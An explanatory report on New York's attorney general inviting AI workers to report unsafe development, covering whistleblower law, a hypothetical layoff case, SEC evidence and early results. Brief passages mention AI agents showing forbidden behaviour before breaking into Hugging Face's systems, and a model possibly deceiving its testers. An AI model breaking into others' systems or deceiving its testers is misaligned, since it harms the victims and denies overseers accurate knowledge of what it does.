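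A company can have a decent policy and still treat critics harshly. The Future of Life Institute notes that Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling barring a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir about the company, with a $50,000 fine for each breach. Meta says she violated a non-disparagement agreement.

### An engineer, a missing test and a layoff

Suppose a large frontier developer with an office in Manhattan releases a model in January 2027. Its transparency report says it tested whether the model could break into banks' computers. On Monday 25 January, its human resources department draws up a list of 60 people to lay off, including an engineer on the testing team.

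On Monday 1 February, the engineer tells her manager that nobody ran the bank test. Sending her concern to the compliance team that afternoon would be evidence that the company took her seriously, while replying "Let's not put that in an email" would be evidence that it wanted to hide the problem.

On Tuesday, the compliance team should preserve the test logs and appoint an investigator who doesn't work with the testing team. The investigator should be able to tell from the logs within a day or two whether a test took place. If the company's systems delete the logs on Friday as usual, the company may lose the only proof that the engineer was mistaken.

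By Thursday 4 February, the investigator has found that the engineer was right and that someone had copied the sentence from the previous model's report. Until now the company could plausibly call this an honest mistake, which the RAISE Act excuses if the statement was also reasonable. The company should correct the report that day, run the test, and tell the engineer what it has done. If an executive leaves the sentence online until a large bank has signed a contract, the company will be knowingly misleading a customer.

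In this case the company neither fixes the problem nor replies to the engineer. On Wednesday 10 February she files a complaint with James's office. Section 740 usually requires her to give the company a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem first, and nine days is probably enough to correct one sentence. A short, honest reply the previous week might have satisfied her. Even if she had still complained, James's investigators would have found that the company had already corrected the mistake.

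On Tuesday 16 February, James's office writes to the company asking for a year of testing records. A vice-president wants to know who complained and asks the security team to check who opened the test folder. This is the riskiest moment for the company because its best defence, if the employee who complained sues, is that the people who chose the names for the layoff didn't know about her complaint. If the search identifies her before the layoff is final, the company may lose that defence, and the vice-president's request will look like evidence of a motive. Section 740 doesn't expressly forbid a company to look for a whistleblower, but it forbids threats, and asking staff one by one whether they contacted the attorney general could easily sound like one.

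Barclays and its chief executive were both fined over such a search. In 2016 the chief executive, Jes Staley, had the bank's security staff try to identify the author of anonymous letters about a senior hire. They failed, but British regulators fined him about £640,000 and New York's Department of Financial Services fined the bank $15 million. The department couldn't simply do the same to an AI developer, because banks have governance duties that AI companies don't. But the department also houses DIGIT, and its officials probably remember the case.

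The company should tell its executives in writing not to look for the source, and let its lawyers collect the records. The engineer's manager will probably guess that she is the source, so he should have no further say over her pay, her duties or whether she keeps her job.

On Thursday 18 February, a lawyer reviews the layoff list. Section 740 doesn't exempt whistleblowers from layoffs, so the company may be able to keep her on the list, depending on how her name got there:

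- If the company is closing her whole team, and recorded that decision on 25 January, its defence is strong.
- If managers chose people by "overall contribution", the defence is weaker. Someone who doesn't know about the complaint should apply the criteria again and keep a record of the result.
- If managers have since removed two of her teammates from the list but left her on it, the company needs a very good explanation. It would be safer to take her off as well.

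Timing alone rarely settles whether a dismissal was retaliation. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch write that almost nobody could prove retaliation in her case. That may be true for outsiders, but an engineer who sued over her layoff could demand every draft of the layoff list. A company that chose her fairly will also want those drafts as evidence.

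The layoff takes place on Friday 26 February. The company offers the engineer severance pay in return for giving up legal claims. In the agreement, the company must not ask her to withdraw her complaint or stop talking to investigators, and it should say clearly that she can take the money and keep helping the state. If a new employer later asks for a reference, the company should give her the same kind it gives the other 59.

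### Trade secrets, security and mistaken reports

The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have lobbied against bills to protect whistleblowers on the grounds that trade secrets could get out. The worry is reasonable, because one training method may be worth more than everything else a company owns, and an agency can leak. But federal law already allows people to report suspected violations to officials in confidence, so a company can't lawfully forbid those reports to protect its secrets. It can limit access to its most valuable files to people who need them, and teach employees that they can often describe a document to an investigator without copying it. When the company itself gives records to an agency, it can ask at the time that they be treated as trade secrets under New York's Freedom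 of Information Law.

Security is a more serious concern, because some information is dangerous no matter who holds it. A record of how a model broke into a bank, for example, could help a criminal do the same. The company can offer to show investigators such material on its own premises, or give them a redacted copy first and then discuss the rest. Agencies often accept arrangements like these, but they don't have to.

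OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 shows how difficult this can be. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company accused Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni of mishandling sensitive information and called it a "breach of trust". They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) report in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the three deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak had been a contact for the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Koch leads AIWI, and he and his co-authors campaign for whistleblowers and strongly criticise OpenAI, but they publish both sides' main claims.

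It isn't clear who is right. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. That could be useful to an attacker. The article also quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who knows of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations and thinks there probably shouldn't be one. He didn't conclude that OpenAI was right to dismiss the people involved.

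Companies that invite in outside evaluators can avoid some of this trouble by writing down which employees may tell them what. In July the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI zero out of ten for protecting reports to outside AI safety bodies and regulators, while Anthropic and Google each scored ten. OpenAI's policy expressly allows reports to regulators, so the zero seems harsh on that point. But the policy makes no similar promise about private evaluators, and it lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. Employees who talk to evaluators as part of their job therefore need to know what they are authorised to share. Companies should also apply their confidentiality rules evenly. If a company fires a researcher for sharing a safety result but only warns a salesperson who leaked a product plan, a court may suspect that the rule was an excuse for firing the researcher.

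Some reports will be wrong. The engineer in the example might not have known that a team in London had run the bank test. Section 740 protects reasonable mistakes, so the company shouldn't punish her for one. It should show her the London test record, which may settle the matter, and give the same record to James's office if investigators ask. OpenAI's policy sensibly excludes knowingly false reports. A company that suspects a lie should take legal advice before disciplining anyone, because a mistaken report and a dishonest one can look the same at first.

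### How much of this applies to which company

A large frontier developer has to consider everything above. It also needs someone on duty at weekends who can recognise a critical safety incident, because New York's 72-hour deadline keeps running then. It can use many of the same systems to comply with California's SB 53. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, explains that SB 53 has the same computing threshold and a stricter tier for large developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less has fewer duties in both states, but SB 53 still protects its safety staff from retaliation.

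A small AI company that trains no frontier model does not have to comply with the RAISE Act. But Section 740 and the SHIELD Act would still cover, for example, a twelve-person company in Brooklyn that runs an AI companion app, though the SHIELD Act lets small businesses scale their safeguards to their size. New York's law on AI companions would matter more to this company than any rule about catastrophic risk. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* explains that this law requires the app to remind users that they aren't talking to a human, including every three hours in a long conversation. An anonymous reporting channel is of limited use in an office of twelve, where everybody knows who is worried about what. An outside lawyer who takes complaints and reports to the whole board would probably work better.

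A business that only uses AI has much less to do. An accounting firm in Albany that buys a chatbot doesn't have to test it for biological weapons risks or register with DIGIT, and the companion law excludes tools that businesses use solely for customer service or internal purposes. As reported, the alert was about companies that develop AI. But the firm is still responsible for what it tells clients and how it protects their data. If it promises that an accountant checks every tax return but sends out the chatbot's work unread, an employee can report that to James's office, and Section 740 protects her just as it protects an engineer at OpenAI's New York office.

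## How the alert was received and whether such invitations work

The alert can produce complaints only if AI workers hear about it, and many probably didn't. Most of the coverage came from outlets that write for New Yorkers. Clark put the alert in the headline of his newsletter, whose readers follow state politics in Albany. FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* closely followed the office's account and quoted no outside expert. Laguerre wrote about the alert for the Utica Phoenix, and Spangler gave it one sentence in a longer story about DIGIT's first hire. Many people who work on frontier models live around San Francisco, and few of them probably saw any of these stories.

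James's 2022 alert about cryptocurrency got wider attention than the AI alert. Bloomberg (2022) reported it to a national business audience, and Schweller covered it for a specialist whistleblowing site within four days. The story was easy to tell because many people had just lost money in the crash. The AI alert named no company and competed with news of Coxon's resignation and the labs' call for a slowdown.

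OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, trade associations, whistleblower groups and AI safety organisations do not appear to have responded publicly to the AI alert by early December 2026. The White House official who complained to Spangler about a patchwork was discussing state AI laws, not the alert. Ben Snyder of Encode AI spoke about whistleblowers in November, but he was discussing the proposed RAISE Act 2.0.

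The companies had reason to stay silent, since criticising the alert would have made them look as if they had something to hide, and praising it might have encouraged complaints. The silence of whistleblower groups is more surprising, because they have long wanted officials to listen to AI workers. They may have missed the alert, or they may have had reservations about workers filing complaints through the portal right away, since AIWI advises workers to get legal and expert guidance before contacting anyone outside the company, and even before raising a concern internally.

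### The case for relying on insiders

Snyder told StateScoop that outsiders learn about AI risks largely from voluntary disclosure and from employees who may be risking their careers. If so, officials who don't hear from employees depend on the companies' own accounts.

Those accounts can come late, as OpenAI's did after the Hugging Face break-in. Koch and his co-authors write that the company also did not disclose at least one other incident for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Sam Altman responded to criticism of the delays by saying, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." The 15-state coalition that the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office joined was also demanding answers about a breach that had already happened.

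These incidents also show that officials don't always need an insider, because the victim may notice when an AI agent breaks into their computer. An insider is much more useful when the evidence never leaves the company, as with a skipped safety test or a model that deceives its developer.

Insiders might also give an earlier warning, since some of OpenAI's staff noticed forbidden behaviour by the agents about six weeks before the main attack on Hugging Face. But if one of them had complained to James in June, her office would still have had to understand the complaint and persuade OpenAI to change its tests within a few weeks. Insiders can probably help her more with proving what a company knew than with preventing an accident.

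The whistleblower lawyers Ronickher and Rothberg argued in Bloomberg Government in January 2026 that, without meaningful oversight, society would have to keep relying on whistleblowers. They cited Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI employee who spoke out in 2024 about the company's use of copyrighted material to build ChatGPT. Their work gives them an interest in this argument, but they also admit that people who take such risks have few protections, so many will stay silent.

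*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) offers some evidence of that silence. In the survey it reports, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42% said they feared that the industry would blacklist them, and 40% feared losing equity. A marketing agency ran the survey, and the question covered concerns about a product's capability or accuracy as well as its safety, so the 82% figure doesn't show how many workers have hidden a danger. Nearly a quarter said that their company overstated what its AI could do, which may matter more to James because she might be able to sue over a false claim of that kind.

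### The objections

Any public invitation attracts complaints from people who are mistaken, angry at a former boss or unable to explain what they saw. The SEC, which has run a whistleblower programme since 2011, received nearly 25,000 tips in its 2024 fiscal year, but two people sent more than 14,000 of them. AI could make this worse, because anyone, including a rival company, can now use a chatbot to write dozens of plausible complaints in an afternoon.

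Investigators can usually identify an invented complaint, before the company hears about it, by asking for details that are easy to check. Someone who really works on a testing team can name the folder that holds the results and say who attended the meeting. The portal's anonymous messaging lets investigators ask such questions without knowing the person's name. But each check takes time, and a small team that receives 500 complaints may not reach the genuine one for months.

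Another worry is that workers will disclose information that should stay secret. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* accepts that executives have reason to fear staff releasing trade secrets "under the guise of whistleblowing", or companies becoming unmanageable. Some AI secrets would also be dangerous in the wrong hands. A state office that stored working instructions for breaking into banks would be an attractive target for hackers, and James's staff can't guarantee they would keep them out.

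A confidential complaint through the portal reveals a secret to far fewer people than a public post, which a frustrated worker might write instead. Coxon's warning on X was general, but someone with a more specific fear might post the evidence too. The office can reduce the risk further by asking for descriptions instead of files. The press accounts mention no warning against uploading source code or model weights, and a plain one would have made the alert safer.

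A stronger objection is that such invitations could make people inside companies less candid. If managers think that any colleague might write to the attorney general, they may put less in writing and invite fewer people to meetings. Safety researchers could then lose access to the information they need to find problems. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers suggests how this might happen. According to Koch and his co-authors, one of the three, Mikita Balesni, says he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Whether or not the dismissals were justified, the three researchers' former colleagues now have a reason to be careful about whom they talk to.

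In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stubben and Welch studied more than a million reports that employees of US public companies made through internal channels. Companies with more reports tended to face fewer lawsuits later and to pay less to settle them. This suggests that managers should worry more about receiving no reports than about receiving many. It doesn't prove that the reports prevented lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. The study also concerns complaints made inside a company, not complaints to a state.

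The alert probably does little to reduce candour further, because employees could already complain to James, the SEC or a journalist. A manager who stops writing things down because of the alert was probably already worried about what those records would show.

Critics can also doubt that lawyers in a state office will understand what an AI researcher tells them. William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, raised this problem at a Senate hearing in September 2024. According to Untold Mag, he recommended a list of government contacts who understood the issues and could act on them. For the examiners in the RAISE Act 2.0, Snyder wants independent experts with the same technical background as the companies' researchers, so that companies can't "run circles around them". The same argument applies to investigators reading a complaint.

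How much this matters depends on the complaint. A lawyer with no technical training can establish that a company promised a test and never ran it. It is much harder to decide whether a model deceived its testers or made a mistake that looked like deception. Even Wijk and colleagues, who are specialists, had to rely on AI agents they considered unreliable to read the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. James's investigators can turn to the ASSET Unit for technical help, though its value will depend on whom it hires. A complainant can make up for some missing expertise by explaining the evidence in plain language and suggesting what to ask the company, but only if investigators can tell when the complainant is wrong.

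### What happened after the cryptocurrency alert

James's August 2022 invitation is the closest precedent. It directed customers to her Investor Protection Bureau and workers to the same portal that the AI alert used. Several large cases followed.

In January 2023 James sued Alex Mashinsky, a founder of the crypto lender Celsius, for defrauding customers. JURIST's *New York attorney general sues crypto trading CEO on fraud charges* (2023) reports her claim that he hid the company's dwindling assets while investors lost billions of dollars. In October 2023 she sued Gemini, Genesis and Digital Currency Group over an investment programme that she said had cost more than 230,000 investors over $1 billion. Genesis settled for $2 billion in May 2024.

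No public record shows that any of these cases began with a whistleblower's tip. Markets Media's *NY Attorney General Sues Cryptocurrency Companies* (2023) credits the findings against Gemini to an investigation by James's office but does not say what started it. Investigators could have opened the Celsius and Genesis cases after reading the news. Celsius froze its customers' accounts in June 2022 and filed for bankruptcy in July, before the alert, and Genesis stopped withdrawals that November.

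An insider may still have helped. The office has good reasons to keep such help secret, and a tip that arrives in the middle of an investigation can be as valuable as one that starts it. Constantine Cannon's *NY Attorney General Secures Historically Large Settlement with Cryptocurrency Companies* (2024) reports that James's office asked for whistleblowers again when it announced the Genesis settlement, so the office evidently thought the method worth repeating. But repeating an invitation takes little effort, so this is weak evidence that the first one worked.

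Crypto workers with good evidence of fraud also had a strong financial reason to send it first to the SEC or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator for futures and similar contracts. The CFTC pays for tips and had published its own alert about virtual currency fraud in 2019. According to Schweller, its chairman said in March 2022 that the agency had received more than 600 tips since the previous October, many about crypto.

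### Evidence from programmes that pay

The SEC publishes more about its whistleblowers than James's office does, for example in its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Phillips and Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, summarises the results for the last two fiscal years, which end in September. The last row divides the total by the number of people.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
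|---|---|---|
| Tips received | About 24,980 | About 27,000 |
| People who received awards | 47 | 48 |
| Total awarded | More than $255 million | More than $60 million |
| Average per person | About $5.4 million | About $1.3 million |

In 2025 the SEC therefore paid one person for roughly every 560 tips it received. The ratio is rough because an award often comes years after the tip. It also understates how many tips are useful, since a tip that leads to a penalty of less than $1 million earns nothing. The 2025 awards related to 31 enforcement actions, according to Phillips and Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026). A programme can evidently be worth running even if it discards nearly all its tips, provided it has enough staff to find the useful ones.

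Whistleblower Network News reports that advocates fear fewer SEC awards will discourage people from coming forward. So far, tips have risen while payments have fallen by about three-quarters. The advocates could still be right, because workers may take years to notice that the SEC is paying less, and two people who submit many tips can distort the count.

Academic research suggests that financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 to identify who first exposed each one. Employees revealed 17% of the cases, more than either the SEC or the companies' auditors. They revealed 41% of cases in health care, where employees can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries.

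The gap suggests that rewards work, though health care differs from other industries in other ways. The study also shows what whistleblowers risk. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. The study covers only frauds that somebody discovered, and nobody knows how many employees kept quiet about the others.

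In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Heese and Pérez-Cavazos studied complaints about dangerous workplaces, which are closer to the kind James wants. The complaints went to the federal safety regulator, which pays no rewards. The study compared states that raised their unemployment benefits with states that did not, and found that employees complained more when benefits rose. Workers will therefore report dangers without payment, but they are more willing when losing their job would hurt less. Unemployment benefits replace only a small part of an AI engineer's pay, so better legal protection would probably help her more.

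New York has no general reward for the complaints James invited, so comparing her call with the SEC's program makes it look more promising than it is. A possible SEC award encourages people to file and also pays for lawyers. Many whistleblower lawyers work for a share of the award, so they turn away weak cases and spend weeks preparing good ones. The SEC gets the benefit of that work for free. A worker who uses James's portal may have to write the complaint herself or pay a lawyer.

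Under Eric Schneiderman, the attorney general's office also proposed rewards for insiders who reported financial fraud, paid from money recovered from the wrongdoers (Insurance Journal, 2015). The office argued that incentives and protection would help it detect more fraud. The legislature never adopted the plan. It would not have covered a complaint about a dangerous but honest AI company, because such a complaint would recover no money.

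AI workers may be unusually willing to act without a reward. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement even though he stood to lose nearly $2 million in equity, as Sayidali and colleagues describe. AIWI puts the equity at 85% of his family's net worth, and the average SEC award in 2025 would not have covered it. But his case is famous partly because it was unusual, and colleagues who weighed the same choice and signed did not make the news.

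His case also shows that publicity can work faster than a complaint. OpenAI backed down without a lawsuit after the press reported on its agreements. AIWI says it is unknown whether his decision directly influenced later policy, though SB 53 and the proposed federal whistleblower law both address concerns he raised. A worker who wants a company to change quickly may reasonably doubt that a confidential form is the best way to achieve that.

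The evidence suggests that an invitation that offers no payment and that few people heard about will probably bring in a small number of complaints, many of them unusable. But only a few companies train frontier models, so one well-documented complaint about one of them could justify reading all the rest.

### Results by early December 2026

Eleven weeks after the alert, James's office does not appear to have published a count of AI complaints or announced an investigation or lawsuit that began with one. The most visible change since September is the ASSET Unit. Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down* (2026) describes the unit's purpose as protecting New Yorkers' safety and privacy from potential harms of AI. James needed people to enforce the RAISE Act from January whether or not anyone had used the portal, so the unit's creation isn't evidence that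 complaints had arrived.

People may have complained even though no results are public. Complaints are confidential, and announcing an investigation early would warn the company and might expose the source. It is also too soon to expect a lawsuit. James sued Mashinsky about five months after the cryptocurrency alert, when his company's collapse was already public, and sued Gemini and Genesis more than fourteen months after it. The same intervals would put a first AI lawsuit between February and November 2027.

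Even then, the public may not learn whether the alert played a part. A court filing might quote a former employee without saying how investigators found them. The SEC must tell Congress each year how many tips it receives, and James could voluntarily publish a yearly total for AI complaints. An industry-wide total without further details would be very unlikely to identify anyone, and other workers could learn from it whether people like them were using the portal.
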